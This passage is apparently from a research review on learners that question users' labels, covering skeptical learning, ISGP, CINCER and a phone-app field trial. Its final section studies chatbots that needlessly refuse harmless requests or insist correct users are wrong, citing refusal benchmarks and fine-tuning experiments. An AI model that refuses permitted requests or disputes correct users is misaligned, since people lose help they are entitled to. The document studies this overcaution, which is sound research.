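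Mao and colleagues also looked at whether misclassified images are confused with unfamiliar ones. For a third method, DivideMix, the AUROC for misclassified images fell from about 0.71 with clean labels to about 0.50 with noisy ones, even though there were fewer mistakes. This is stronger evidence against label noise than the 2024 benchmark provides, because confidence in that benchmark performed close to chance on misclassified images whatever the classifier's accuracy. But most of Mao and colleagues' results come from single training runs, and the results with real labelling mistakes are mixed. On a collection of food photographs with labels from the web, RRL had both the highest accuracy and the highest AUROC.

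A partial fix is to create artificial features near class boundaries during training and teach the network to score them as unfamiliar. When Mao and colleagues added this to the PSSCL method, AUROC on images very different from the training data rose from 0.875 to 0.937 with 40% class-conditional noise, and accuracy did not fall. The fix worked less consistently on more similar images.

In one experiment, label noise made only some unfamiliar inputs harder to recognise. Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues (2025), in *COOkeD*, fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, with clean labels and with labels containing about 40% human mistakes. Using confidence as the score, AUROC on CIFAR-10 pictures, which look much like the training images, fell from 0.832 with clean labels to 0.716 with noisy ones. On pictures of house numbers, it was 0.813 with clean labels and 0.814 with noisy ones.

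They also tried CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. They kept its features fixed and trained only a final layer on the labels. Its AUROC fell less on CIFAR-10, from 0.799 to 0.746, and hardly changed on house numbers, from 0.933 to 0.928. Wrong labels can't distort features that training doesn't change, which probably explains part of this robustness. In the 2024 benchmark, by contrast, noise tended to reduce detection most on the unfamiliar collections that were easiest to detect with clean labels. Most of those networks were not pretrained, so pretraining may help preserve detection of images very different from the training data, while similar ones remain hard to recognise as unfamiliar.

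There seems to be no comparable benchmark for text. In *Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification*, Agro and Aldarmaki (2023) report that earlier studies found that BERT, a widely used language model, still classified texts well after training with many random label errors. They caution that real mistakes are not random. Good accuracy after noisy training would also be weak evidence that a text classifier recognises unfamiliar messages, since RRL's accuracy on images was a poor guide to how well it recognised unfamiliar ones.

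## Simulations of learners that ask for labels and challenge the answers

The image classifiers in these benchmarks learned from a fixed set of labels. A phone assistant partly chooses its own labels, because it decides which readings to ask about and which answers to question. If its confidence is wrong, it may never collect the labels that would correct it. Researchers have studied this problem mainly in simulations, where a program answers in place of the user.

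### The original skeptical learner

Zeni and colleagues introduced skeptical learning in 2019, and Zhang's *Personal Context Recognition from Sensors* (2022) describes the algorithm in detail. A random forest predicts the user's location, and the learner keeps two rough estimates of trust for each label. Trust in the machine starts at 0 and is the share of the forest's past predictions of that label that were right. Trust in the user starts at 1 and is the same share for her answers.

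The learner multiplies the forest's probability for the predicted label by its trust in the machine for that label. It uses this product, here called the adjusted confidence, to decide when to ask for a label and when to challenge the answer. Both decisions use the same threshold, which Zhang set to 0.2.

Learning goes through three stages. In the first, the learner asks about every reading, accepts every answer and retrains. The second begins once its adjusted confidence would have been high enough to challenge the answer on more than a tenth of past readings. The learner still asks about every reading but now also challenges answers. The third begins when fewer than a tenth of past readings have an adjusted confidence of 0.2 or less. The learner then asks only about readings with an adjusted confidence at or below 0.2, and it never returns to an earlier stage.

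When the user's answer conflicts with the prediction, the learner challenges her if

trust in the machine × forest's probability > 0.2 × trust in the user

Suppose the forest gives "university" a probability of 0.7 and 80% of its past "university" predictions were right, so the left side is 0.56. The user answers "elsewhere", a label on which she has been right 90% of the time, so the right side is 0.18 and the learner challenges her. If she had answered "library", there would have been no conflict, because the learner's hierarchy of places includes the library in the university.

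The user's record has little effect on this rule, because trust in her can't exceed 1 and so the right side can't exceed 0.2. In the second stage, the learner challenges her whenever they disagree and its adjusted confidence is above 0.2, even if she has never made a mistake. In the third stage, it asks only when its adjusted confidence is 0.2 or less, so it never challenges a user with a perfect record, and challenges one with a trust of 0.9 only when its adjusted confidence is between 0.18 and 0.2. The learner is therefore mostly at risk of challenging constantly in the second stage and of refusing to ask in the third.

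If the user stands by her answer, trust in the machine falls slowly, because Zhang averaged over the whole history. After 100 correct "university" predictions and ten wrong ones, trust is still 0.91, and it would take 400 wrong ones to bring it down to 0.2. But the forest also retrains on the answers she confirms, so it should learn to recognise the gym long before then.

### Replaying students' answers

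Zhang tested the algorithm on data from 72 students, whose phones had recorded sensor readings and prompted them every half hour to report where they were. A program worked out the true location from maps of university buildings and from where each student spent most nights, and labelled everywhere else "others". By this standard, 65 of the 72 students had given wrong labels more than 10% of the time. The main test used the 42 students who had done so more than 20% of the time. Whenever the learner challenged an answer, the program supplied the true label.

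The results use the F1 score, which for one class combines precision (the share of the learner's "home" answers that are right) with recall (the share of home readings that it labels "home"):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On each student's last 15% of readings, the F1 score, averaged over the classes, was 0.51 with challenges and 0.38 without them, where 1 is perfect. Most of the challenges were justified. Results varied between students, from 0.96 down to 0.12 for one whose model always predicted the same place. Zhang traces some of these failures to long runs of a single label, which can occur without any wrong answers, for example when a student spends a weekend at home.

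Zhang, Zeni and colleagues (2022), in *Skeptical Learning*, compared a later version with three simpler learners. One accepts every answer, one challenges every answer, and one discards any answer that conflicts with a confident prediction. For the least reliable students, who gave wrong labels more than 25% of the time, the four learners differed most on places other than home and the university. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts of right and wrong predictions.

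| Treatment of answers | "Other location" readings recognised |
|---|---|
| Accept every answer | 3% |
| Discard conflicting answers | 0% |
| Skeptical learning | 40% |
| Challenge every answer | 82% |

Discarding conflicting answers did so badly because a correct answer from an unfamiliar place usually conflicts with the learner's prediction, so the learner throws away the examples it most needs. The phone assistant, for example, would delete the user's first reports from her new gym.

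Skeptical learning challenged the most reliable students 13% as often as the learner that challenges everything did, and the least reliable students 23% as often. This difference may have had little to do with trust, since people who make more mistakes also disagree with the predictions more often.

### The diagnosis of 2020

Bontempelli and colleagues argued that this design would fail outside the laboratory because the forest is over-confident far from its training data. The learner would challenge correct answers in the second stage and fail to ask for labels in the third. The stages worsen the problem because questions become rare on the assumption that learning is nearly finished, but people keep visiting new places.

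Bontempelli (2024), in *Human-Machine Alignment for Context Recognition in the Wild*, adds that wrong labels can enter the training data during the first stage, because the learner can't yet challenge any answer.

### How ISGP decides

In Incremental Skeptical Gaussian Processes (ISGP), Bontempelli and colleagues replaced the forest with a Gaussian process for each label and removed the stages. Each process gives its label a mean score μ for a reading, and all the labels share one standard deviation σ, which grows with distance from the data.

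The learner first predicts the label with the highest mean, and then asks the user with probability

chance of a label request = 1 − Φ(μ of predicted label / σ)

where Φ(z) is again the share of the standard bell curve below z. If her answer is the same as the prediction, the learner accepts it. If not, it challenges her with probability

chance of a challenge = Φ((μ of predicted label − μ of user's label) / σ)

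A label the learner has not met before becomes a new class.

The table applies the formulas to a reading close to the training data and to one from a new gym. The user disagrees with the prediction in both cases. Her label has a mean of 0.1 near the data and 0 at the gym, where "gym" is a new label.

| | Near the data | At the new gym |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of predicted label | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| Standard deviation | 0.4 | 1 |
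| Chance of a label request | 2% | 48% |
| Chance of a challenge after her answer | 96% | 52% |

With the first formula, the learner asks about roughly one in 44 readings near the training data and nearly half of those at the gym, as Bontempelli and colleagues intended.

The second formula works less well at the gym. The user is right and the learner has almost no information about the place, so it ought to accept her answers, but it challenges about half of those it requests. For any label the learner has already seen, the chance of a challenge can't fall below one half. The predicted label has the highest mean by definition, so the difference between the means is never negative and Φ is never below 0.5.

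The formula also leaves out the user's record. Her past answers matter only through the labels the learner has stored, so being right a hundred times at home doesn't make the learner less likely to challenge her at the gym. ISGP therefore only partly solves the problem of challenging people regardless of their record. It challenges her less at the gym than a very confident learner would, but for reasons unrelated to her reliability.

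Bontempelli and colleagues also simplify the challenge formula by treating the processes for the two labels as independent, which they call a strong assumption. If the processes were independent, the difference between their scores would have a standard deviation of √2 × σ instead of σ. That would lower the chance of a challenge near the data from 96% to 89% and leave the chance at the gym almost unchanged.

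The learner makes both decisions by random draw so that it doesn't rely too heavily on its own model early on. The original forest version uses a fixed cutoff and never asks about a reading above it. With random draws, even a 2% chance of asking leads to a question eventually.

### Where ISGP can still be too sure

Even a Gaussian process can be over-confident near a wrong label. How much this matters depends on the smoothing parameter ρ. Bontempelli and colleagues set ρ to 10⁻⁸ in their simulation, so each process fitted its stored labels almost exactly, even when 40% of the user's first answers were wrong.

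Suppose the assistant has a single reading from the gym, which the user mistakenly labelled "university". On her next visit, the reading is half a unit away, and the length scale is 2, as in the simulation. The mean for "university" is 0.97 and the standard deviation 0.25, so the chance of a label request is about 4 in 100,000, and the learner in effect never asks about the gym again. With ρ² = 0.25, the mean would be 0.78, the standard deviation 0.71 and the chance of a request 14%.

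Here the wrong label does cause the learner not to ask for a label, and this happens close to the training data. If the user had labelled the first reading correctly, the same confidence would have been justified.

Conflicting labels cause a different problem, because they don't raise the standard deviation. Suppose two identical readings have the labels "home" and "university". Each label has a mean of 0.5, and with almost no smoothing the standard deviation is close to zero. The request formula only tests whether the predicted label's score is likely to be above zero. A mean of 0.5 with almost no uncertainty passes this test, so the learner doesn't ask for a label, even though its evidence is evenly split.

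More smoothing helps only a little. With ρ² = 0.1, the chance of a question is 11% for the two conflicting labels, compared with 0.7% if both labels are "home".

Bontempelli and colleagues note that the request rule uses only the predicted label, and suggest using a combined probability for all the labels instead. But their formula raises e to the power of each label's probability and divides each result by their total. With three labels, the highest possible result is e/(e + 2) ≈ 0.58. A learner that used it would ask about at least 42% of readings, even when it was certain, so the suggestion would need a different formula.

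### Six clusters of points

The first experiment used 100 points drawn from six bell-shaped clusters on a plane, with one cluster per class. A simulated user gave a wrong label either 10% or 40% of the time. The points arrived either in random order or one cluster at a time, with the second order imitating a person who keeps going to new places.

When the learner challenged a wrong answer, the simulated user could be wrong again at the same rate. At the higher noise level, 16% of labels would stay wrong even if the learner challenged every mistake. Zeni and colleagues used a simulated user who always told the truth when challenged, and Bontempelli and colleagues report that this made no substantial difference.

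The forest's threshold determines how long its first two stages last, and therefore the number of questions. Bontempelli and colleagues tuned the threshold twice, once to match ISGP's F1 and once to match ISGP's number of questions.

| Forest tuned to match | 10% noise, random order | 10% noise, one cluster at a time | 40% noise, either order |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISGP's F1 | did well, about 5% ahead of ISGP | tended to ask about every point | tended to ask about every point |
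| ISGP's number of questions | soon stopped asking | stopped asking, with very poor predictions | soon stopped asking |

The forest succeeded in only one of these conditions, where noise was low, the order was random and it could ask many questions. When it was limited to as few questions as ISGP asked, the researchers had to force it to request at least ten labels.

Bontempelli and colleagues compared ISGP with a version that never challenged the user and one that always did. ISGP had a higher F1 than the version that never challenged in every condition, and asked 10 to 20 more questions. Its F1 was almost the same as that of the version that always challenged with 10% noise, and close to it with 40%.

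### Is label noise to blame?

Bontempelli and colleagues say their method avoids over-confidence even when labels are noisy. The experiment gives little evidence that wrong labels made the forest over-confident.

With few questions and random order, the forest stopped asking at both 10% and 40% noise. When the researchers instead tuned it to match ISGP's F1, it succeeded at 10% noise but failed at 40% by asking too much. Neither comparison shows that raising the noise made the forest stop asking.

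The order of the points better explains the worst results. At 10% noise, a forest that did well in random order failed when the clusters arrived one at a time. This could happen without any wrong labels. Suppose the first cluster is red and the user labels every point correctly. Every tree has been trained only on red examples, so the forest predicts red everywhere with a probability of 1, and its record is perfect. Its adjusted confidence is therefore 1 when the first blue point arrives, so it doesn't ask for a label.

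Wrong labels could even make a question more likely in this case. If they reduced the forest's probability for red to 0.6 and its trust in its own predictions to 0.6, the adjusted confidence would be 0.36, still above Zhang's threshold of 0.2 but much closer to it.

Bontempelli and colleagues don't report a run with clean labels, which would settle whether noise matters here. The closest substitute is the learner in the 2022 comparison that challenges every answer, because it trains a forest on true labels. But it receives a label for every reading, so its results can't show when such a forest would stop asking for labels.

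The comparison also changes several things at once. ISGP uses a different learner from the original, decides whether to ask by a random draw, has no stages and judges the user differently. The results show that ISGP works better as a whole, but not how much of the gain comes from the Gaussian process. Testing a forest with ISGP's rules for asking and challenging, or a Gaussian process with the three stages, could show this.

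The type of learner probably matters, since the theory for distant inputs predicts the difference and also holds with clean labels. The simulation is good evidence that an over-confident learner can stop asking for labels and then fail to learn, but weak evidence that label noise caused the over-confidence.

### The same test with phone data

Bontempelli and colleagues then replayed the readings from the 72 students. The learners chose between "home", "university" and "others", and the researchers tuned the forest to ask as many questions as ISGP. The forest's F1 stopped improving after about 70 readings, while ISGP's kept rising until about 200. The researchers attribute the difference to the forest being over-confident and rarely requesting labels for new readings. ISGP challenged only about 15 answers.

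These labels contain real human mistakes, so the result is more relevant to the phone assistant than the coloured clusters are. The three labels stay the same, but "others" covers every new place a student visits, so a forest can still miss unfamiliar locations. It could also stop learning because of long stretches at home, as Zhang observed.

The smoothing may have been more realistic in this test. The 2020 paper lists a white-noise term as part of the similarity score, which lets a Gaussian process treat some labels as errors. Bontempelli's 2024 formula omits this term, so it is unclear how much noise the learner allowed for.

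The phone data could also have provided the missing comparison, by replaying the readings once with the students' own answers and once with the true locations. This would show whether the forest stops querying labels sooner with the students' answers. The order of the readings and the mix of places would be identical, so any difference would come from the labels.

### Mistaken challenges do no damage in simulation

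Bontempelli and colleagues describe the forest failing to ask for labels in several conditions. When they discuss their results, they don't mention it repeatedly challenging reliable users, so that part of the diagnosis remains mostly a prediction.

The simulations understate the harm done when the learner challenges a correct answer, because the simulated user always stands by it. A real user might assume the phone is right and change "gym" to "university", adding a wrong label to the training data. In the 2020 simulation, a mistaken challenge counts the same as an ordinary question and has no other effect.

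Simulated users don't get annoyed by repeated challenges, but a real user might start to ignore the app or tap whatever answer dismisses the question. Her label noise would then depend on how often the learner had challenged her, whereas the simulations keep it fixed at 10% or 40%.

### Finding the old mistake behind a new suspicion

Both versions of skeptical learning check only the newest answer. Suppose the user taps "university" by mistake on her first two visits to the gym and the learner accepts both answers. On the third visit she answers "gym", and the learner challenges her because of her earlier mistakes. She stands by her answer, so the learner stores the correct label, but the two wrong labels stay in the data and can cause another challenge the following week.

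*Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations* proposes a method called CINCER that also shows her one of the old readings. It first measures how suspicious her answer is:

margin = probability of the predicted label − probability of the user's label

If the margin is 0.2 or more, CINCER looks for a counter-example, the stored example that contributes most to the low probability of the annotator's new answer. She can then correct the new label, the old one or both.

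Label noise also affects the margin. With two classes and 40% symmetric noise, a learner that matches the noisy frequencies gives the labels probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a margin of 0.2. With slightly more noise, the margin would fall below 0.2 and the learner would never object. A learner that has memorised its labels might have a margin close to 1, whether or not the user is mistaken.

To find the counter-example directly, one would remove each stored example in turn, retrain and see how much the probability of the user's answer rises. That is too slow for someone waiting with a phone in her hand, so CINCER estimates the effect from gradients. An example's gradient, written ∇ℓ, is the direction in which to change the model's weights to increase the loss on that example most quickly. The score of a stored example is

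score = −∇ℓ(new example)ᵀ F⁻¹ ∇ℓ(stored example)

If the two gradients point in opposite directions, a change that improves the fit to one example worsens the fit to the other, and the score is high. The Fisher information matrix, F, accounts for how strongly each weight affects the model's probabilities. CINCER calculates it for the last layer only, which took much less computation and found wrong labels nearly as well. It also considers only stored examples that have the predicted label, so that the user can see why the example supports the prediction.

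The experiments used data on incomes, breast tumours, newsgroup posts, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, with 20% of the training labels wrong. Each model started with 100 labelled examples, or 500 for the newsgroup posts, a fifth of them mislabelled. CINCER cleaned between 33% and 80% more labels than the alternatives and had a higher F1. It detected about 75% of the wrong labels, compared with 50% for the other methods. About 5% of its questions involved only correct labels.

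The methods asked a similar number of questions, for example 37 on the handwritten digits. But each CINCER question shows two examples, so the user may have to check 74 labels instead of 37. Some of CINCER's advantage must come from this extra work. But deleting the counter-example whenever the user confirmed her new label worked less well than correcting it, even though both methods show the same pairs, so the extra work can't explain the whole advantage.

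Early stopping may also have affected the results. The neural networks stopped training once they fitted 90% of their training labels. If 20% of the labels are wrong and a network fits all the correct ones first, it has fitted half of the wrong ones by the time it stops. In these experiments, stopping at 90% made the models considerably more stable. A network trained until it fitted every label might have challenged different answers.

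CINCER would be harder to use on a phone. A person can compare two pictures of handwritten digits at a glance, but Bontempelli points out that it is not obvious how she would compare sensor data such as accelerometer readings. Bontempelli also warns that users forget, so asking someone what she was doing one morning a week ago may not recover the right label. If she guesses, the correction could add a new mistake.

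### Other annotators and changing labels

Much other research on questioning unreliable annotators studies paid workers or experts. When several people are available, a system can combine their answers or send a doubtful example to the most reliable person. The phone assistant can ask only its user, since nobody else knows where her home is.

*Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations* describes a 2018 method by Kremer, Sha and Igel that comes closer to skeptical learning. It learns a classifier together with a model of how the labels go wrong, which lets it estimate the noise rate directly. It then asks an expert to check suspicious examples that have a large effect on the classifier. Unlike ISGP, it does not treat stored labels as almost free of error. But it chooses from a complete collection of examples, whereas a phone receives one reading at a time and has to ask before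 the user forgets.

Bontempelli also considers labels that were once right but no longer are. ISGP assumes that a place keeps its label, so if the user moves house, the readings from her old flat stay in the data as "home". If she later reports "visiting a friend" from the old building, her answer conflicts with many correct past labels, and ISGP will probably challenge it. A learner that doesn't check for such changes in a user's life may treat them as label noise. The system TRCKD looks for them automatically, asks the user to help identify what has changed, and then updates or removes the outdated examples.

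## A field trial in which a phone app challenged its users

In October 2025, Bontempelli and colleagues reported a trial in which students at the University of Trento ran the app on their own phones for four weeks. Unlike simulated users, the students could answer late or forget where they had been. Anyone who completed at least 75% of the questions earned €30. Of the 77 people who installed the app, 58 sent data. The 42 who filled in a questionnaire all came from the computer science department, and 90% of them were men.

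The trial used ISGP, the Gaussian process version of skeptical learning meant to avoid over-confidence, with a separate model for each student. Each model predicted the student's location. The app also asked students where they were, offering 18 options grouped under university, home, travelling and other.

| Week | "Where are you now?" | Question at 7 pm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | every half hour | none |
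| 2 and 3 | every half hour | a challenge for each suspicious answer |
| 4 | not asked | a list of the day's predicted locations, from which the student picked the wrong ones |

Each challenge gave a time and the predicted location, and asked if the prediction was correct. A student who tapped "no" then had to say where she had been. The app sent the day's challenges together to interrupt students only once, so a challenge could be about a place the student had left many hours earlier. In his thesis, Bontempelli accepts that some students may have forgotten where they had been.

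For the first three weeks, the app asked for a label about every half hour, however confident the learner was, because sensor data reached the server too late for the learner to decide when to ask. The trial therefore tested challenges but could not test whether the learner would decline to request a label.

### What students did with the challenges

On most days, more than half of the challenges went unanswered, because the phone was offline or the student did not respond within 12 hours. Students accepted the learner's label in 25% of the challenges they did answer. When they rejected it, they repeated their first answer 80% of the time. For every 100 answered challenges, that gives:

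| Student's response | Number |
|---|---|
| Accepted the learner's label | 25 |
| Repeated the first answer | 60 |
| Gave another label | 15 |

Bontempelli and colleagues count only the 25 as justified challenges. In another 15, the student also gave up her first answer, so the challenge may have been justified even though the learner's suggested place was wrong. That would make up to 40 useful challenges in 100. But some of the 15 changes may be trivial, such as from "my faculty" to "other faculty", and others may come from poor memory.

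The students had to answer 175 questions to produce those 40 changes, because each of the 75 rejections led to a second question. If half of all challenges went unanswered, the app sent 200 challenges to get 100 answers.

### No gain in prediction

The researchers compared the learner with a version that never challenged anyone. The two had overlapping F1 scores, so on average the challenges did not improve the predictions.

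One likely reason is that the challenges changed few labels. Suppose the app challenged a fifth of a student's answers in weeks two and three, and she responded to half of the challenges. If 40% of her responses changed the label, only 4% of her labels from those weeks would change. The app never challenged the labels from week one, when the learner accepted everything, so any mistakes from that week stayed in the training data.

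Scoring the predictions against the students' own labels may also have hidden an improvement. If a student in a bar reports "university" and the learner correctly predicts "other", the prediction counts as an error. Zhang found that this way of scoring can reverse the result. In a replay of earlier students' data, challenges raised F1 measured against true locations but lowered it measured against the students' own labels. Zhang concludes that challenging people is pointless if the aim is to learn their own view of where they are. Bontempelli and colleagues do want to learn the user's own view, so for them a challenge is useful only for catching slips that the user would want to correct.

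The researchers chose to study location partly because they could use GPS coordinates to check who was really at home or at the university, but they don't report doing so. The F1 comparison covers weeks three and four, yet the app had stopped asking for locations by week four, and the paper doesn't explain where that week's correct answers came from.

The results were more favourable in the final week, when students rated an average of 76% of the predicted labels as correct. Bontempelli and colleagues see this as a sign that the learner could answer some questions on the user's behalf. The figure is probably too high, because any prediction that a student didn't mark as wrong counted as correct. The predictions came in lists of about 30 on average, and the quickest reply was to tap "all correct", which students did for a quarter of the lists they answered. They left more than half of the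 lists unanswered.

The 76% should also be compared with a baseline. "Home" was by far the most common answer in the first three weeks. If students spent 70% of their half hours at home, a learner that always predicted "home" would score 70%.

### What the share of upheld challenges measures

A user upholds a challenge when she accepts the learner's label. If users uphold only 25% of challenges, the learner may seem badly over-confident, but that percentage also depends on how often the users are wrong. Suppose a learner challenges 60% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones, and users admit every mistake it points out. The table shows the results for 1,000 answers.

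| | 30% of answers wrong | 5% of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers challenged | 180 | 30 |
| Correct answers challenged | 70 | 95 |
| Share of challenges upheld | 72% | 24% |

The learner is equally good at spotting mistakes in both columns. A share of 25% could therefore come from a fairly good learner and careful users. The users in Zhang's replay, where most challenges were justified, were much less careful. The share also leaves out the mistakes that the learner never challenged, which are 40% of all mistakes in each column.

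The share also does not measure confidence. If the trial kept the challenge formula from 2020, the learner often challenged users even where it had almost no evidence. Detecting over-confidence would require the learner's confidence in each challenged prediction, which Bontempelli and colleagues do not report.

The researchers also did not vary the amount of label noise or give any students the original random forest. The trial therefore can't show whether wrong labels make a model overconfident, or whether the Gaussian process prevented an error that the forest would have made.

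### Which users benefit

Zeni and colleagues concluded in 2019 that users differ too much for one approach to suit everyone. They identified four common types of user, which Zhang describes in detail. The results in the table come from replayed data, with a program answering the challenges.

| Type of user | Her first answers | Effect of challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Inattentive | often wrong and inconsistent | many justified challenges and the largest benefit |
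| Predictable | often wrong, but consistently so | a large benefit after a delay |
| Reliable | mostly right | few challenges, with no benefit or harm |
| Tricksy | "home" far more often than is true | few challenges, which almost never uncover a mistake |

The tricksy user fools the learner because it comes to treat her labels as correct. Her GPS data would have revealed the false ones, since she labelled too many different places "home", but Zhang withheld that data from the learner because the program that supplied the true locations relied on it. A real app could let the learner use GPS data.

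A program that always gives the true location is a reasonable substitute for an inattentive user, who may well correct a mistake when she looks again. It is a less convincing substitute for a predictable user, because a student who calls the bar "university" every afternoon will probably say the same at seven in the evening. The benefit in the second row may therefore largely disappear with real people.

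The benefit of skeptical learning also depended on how many of a student's labels were wrong. In the 2022 comparison by Zhang and colleagues, its F1 was only slightly higher than that of accepting every answer for students with at most 10% wrong labels, but 0.20 higher for those with more than 25% wrong.

The trial's results look like those of reliable users. In his 2024 thesis, Bontempelli says that the participants were attentive and so gave correct answers. The 2025 paper claims only that they were consistent, which fits the evidence better because people can be consistently wrong. Zhang had grouped earlier students' answers by GPS position and scored how consistently each student labelled the same place, with 1 meaning always the same label. The average was 0.69, against 0.38 for labels drawn at random in the same proportions. Yet most of those students had given the wrong location more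 than 10% of the time.

Bontempelli and colleagues suggest that participants stayed consistent because the trial was short and asked only about location. Asking only about location may have helped, since the earlier students also had to report what they were doing and who they were with. But those students answered for only one week, so the trial's short length is a poor explanation for any difference between the groups. Without a GPS check, it is unclear whether the new participants were more accurate or stood by their mistakes.

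### How people react to being challenged

Some students may have been annoyed by the challenges and rejected the learner's label every time, according to the trial's paper. In that case, the learner was right more often than the 25% suggests. The design of the question may have had the opposite effect. Answering "yes" ended the exchange and "no" led to another question, so a student in a hurry had a reason to agree with a wrong prediction. People also sometimes defer to sensor feedback, even about their own emotions.

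Some students may have left because they were annoyed. The number sending sensor data fell from 48 in the first week to 37 in the last. The trial cannot show how many left because of the challenges, because every student could receive them. The version that never challenged was a second model, and no separate group of people used it. If the evening challenges made students answer more carefully the next day, both models could have learned from the better answers, and the comparison would have missed this benefit.

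The research plan included a focus group to ask participants how it felt to be challenged by the app. The plan was to invite ten of the most active participants, who were probably the least likely to have found the app irritating, and pay them an extra €10 for attending. Neither the thesis nor the 2025 paper reports what anyone said.

Prompts from a machine worked better in a different setting in *LabelAId* (Li, 2024), which tested AI advice for people who label pavement features in street images for Project Sidewalk. A typical mistake is to label a driveway as a kerb ramp. One group received advice while they worked and the other did not. The advice improved precision, the share of labels that were right, by up to 19% without slowing people down. Those who received it also felt more capable, though both groups learned about the same amount.

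The success of *LabelAId* is a weak guide to how a student would react to a challenge from the app. The labellers could look at the picture again, and the system might know more than they did about kerb ramps. A student asked at seven in the evening about her morning has only her memory to check, and she usually knows better than the app where she was.

A better test of the learner's challenges would hide its prediction from the person checking the label. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), two experts relabelled examples without seeing the original label or the language model's answer, then discussed their disagreements. Of the labels they changed during discussion, 69.3% changed in the same direction, apparently because contradictions are easy to miss at first. Since even careful annotators change their minds, a changed answer doesn't by itself show that the learner's challenge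 was justified.

The phone app could simply ask "Where were you at 10:30?" about the answers the learner flags as doubtful and about some others picked at random. Suppose students changed 40% of the flagged answers. If they also changed 35% of the random ones, the flags would be nearly worthless. If they changed only 5% of the random ones, the learner would be good at finding answers that people want to correct.

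## Whether language models' needless refusals and disputes have the same cause

Chatbots built on language models sometimes fail in ways similar to the phone assistant. They may refuse a harmless request, guess at an ambiguous one instead of asking what the user means, or insist that a user is wrong when she is right. Wrong training labels could in principle contribute to all three failures. However, experiments on refusals mostly point to other causes, and very few experiments have tested the effect of the labels by changing them.

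| Possible link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The choice and wording of training examples affects needless refusals | several experiments, all with correct examples |
| Reversed preference labels affect needless refusals | one experiment, in which nobody knows which labels are correct |
| Random preference labels make reward models less accurate | tested directly |
| Wrong preference labels make reward models over-confident | analogy with classifiers |
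| One-sided training makes models reject correct users | tested, but without wrong labels |
| Label noise makes models dispute correct answers | analogy |
| Label noise makes models ask too few clarifying questions | analogy |

A language model first learns to predict text. Its developers then fine-tune it on example requests, each paired with an answer to imitate. Most developers also use preference labels, which mark the better of two answers to the same request. A wrong label can be either a bad example answer, such as a refusal of a harmless request, or a preference label that favours the worse answer.

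### Why models refuse harmless requests

Refusal benchmarks consist of requests like "How to kill a python process", which contains a violent word but is about stopping a computer program. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 models on about 1,100 such requests. GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered fewer than half, while DeepSeek-R1 answered 87.5%. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested. The benchmark was also hard by design, since it kept only requests that at least one model had refused. On four older benchmarks, the same set of models refused between 6% and 20% of requests on average.

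One explanation is that models treat harmless and harmful requests as similar. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, fine-tuned three small models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. The two larger models then refused more than 90% of harmful requests, but refusals of requests that only looked harmful rose above 20%. When a model trains on a refusal to request x, its probability of refusing another request x′ changes roughly in proportion to a similarity score:

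change in probability of refusing x′ ∝ K(x′, x)

The score K between two requests is high when the weight changes that affect the model's output for one also affect its output for the other. Lu and colleagues tracked it for 25 harmful requests, 25 harmless lookalikes and 25 ordinary requests. The score between harmful requests and their lookalikes was high and hardly changed during training, so each refusal the model learned also made it more likely to refuse the lookalikes.

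The researchers then added a training stage before the safety training, which pushed apart the model's internal features for 500 harmful requests and 250 harmless lookalikes. Needless refusals fell, with little loss of safety. This is better evidence of a cause than the similarity scores, because refusals fell after the researchers reduced the similarity. The 250 lookalikes came from XSTest, which was also one of the five benchmarks for needless refusals, so the other four give a fairer test.

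A related explanation is that models learn to refuse harmless wording that appears in harmful training requests. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, removed the harmful part of each such request. For example, a request about stealing documents from a filing cabinet became one about retrieving them legally. After safety training that also included ordinary examples, a version of Llama 3 refused 71% of these harmless requests, up from 4%. When the researchers reworded the requests so heavily that some of the original details disappeared, it refused 45%. Refusals became less common as requests moved away from the training data.

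Maths questions fit this pattern less well. After safety training with about 22,000 ordinary instructions, the same model refused 96% of the maths questions in one benchmark and 99% of questions about databases, though neither looks much like a harmful request. Xue and colleagues then replaced the ordinary instructions with 248 harmless examples built from the harmful requests. Refusals fell to 1% for maths and 5% for databases, but the share of harmful requests the model failed to refuse rose from 1.4% to 8.0% on one benchmark.

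The reason 248 examples worked so much better than 22,000 is unclear. The ordinary instructions may have differed from the harmful requests in style as well as content, so the model could learn to refuse anything that didn't look like an ordinary instruction. With matched examples, harm is the main difference left. If that is right, the maths result is the closest parallel here to a classifier that is confident far from its training data, although it happened without anyone adding wrong labels.

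The wording of the refusals matters too. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned four models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests. They changed only the form of the answers to the harmful requests. Some included a stock sentence such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and others only explained what was wrong with the request. The table gives results for two of the models on one benchmark of harmless requests and one of harmful requests.

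| Training answers to harmful requests | Harmless requests answered: Llama | Harmless requests answered: Mistral | Harmful requests answered: Llama | Harmful requests answered: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock sentence, then explanation | 39% | 49% | 2% | 0% |
| Stock sentence only | 48% | 56% | 2% | 1% |
| Explanation, then stock sentence | 60% | 60% | 4% | 2% |
| Explanation only | 71% | 75% | 6% | 6% |
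| Explanation that names the requested action | 80% | 83% | 5% | 8% |

Kim and Kim conclude that stock sentences lead models to rely on superficial features of a request. A stock sentence fits every harmful request, so the model can learn to produce it in response to a single alarming word. But to explain why counterfeiting is illegal, the model has to take account of what the request is about. The experiment changed the training targets, but every version of the answers was an appropriate response to a harmful request, so it tests the form of the labels and not label noise.

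An earlier result seems to conflict with this one. Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses*, used no refusals in training. They collected harmful answers from a model and penalised it for producing anything similar. As the models became safer, they still began to refuse harmless requests that looked harmful, and the researchers concluded that refusal examples were not the cause of these needless refusals.

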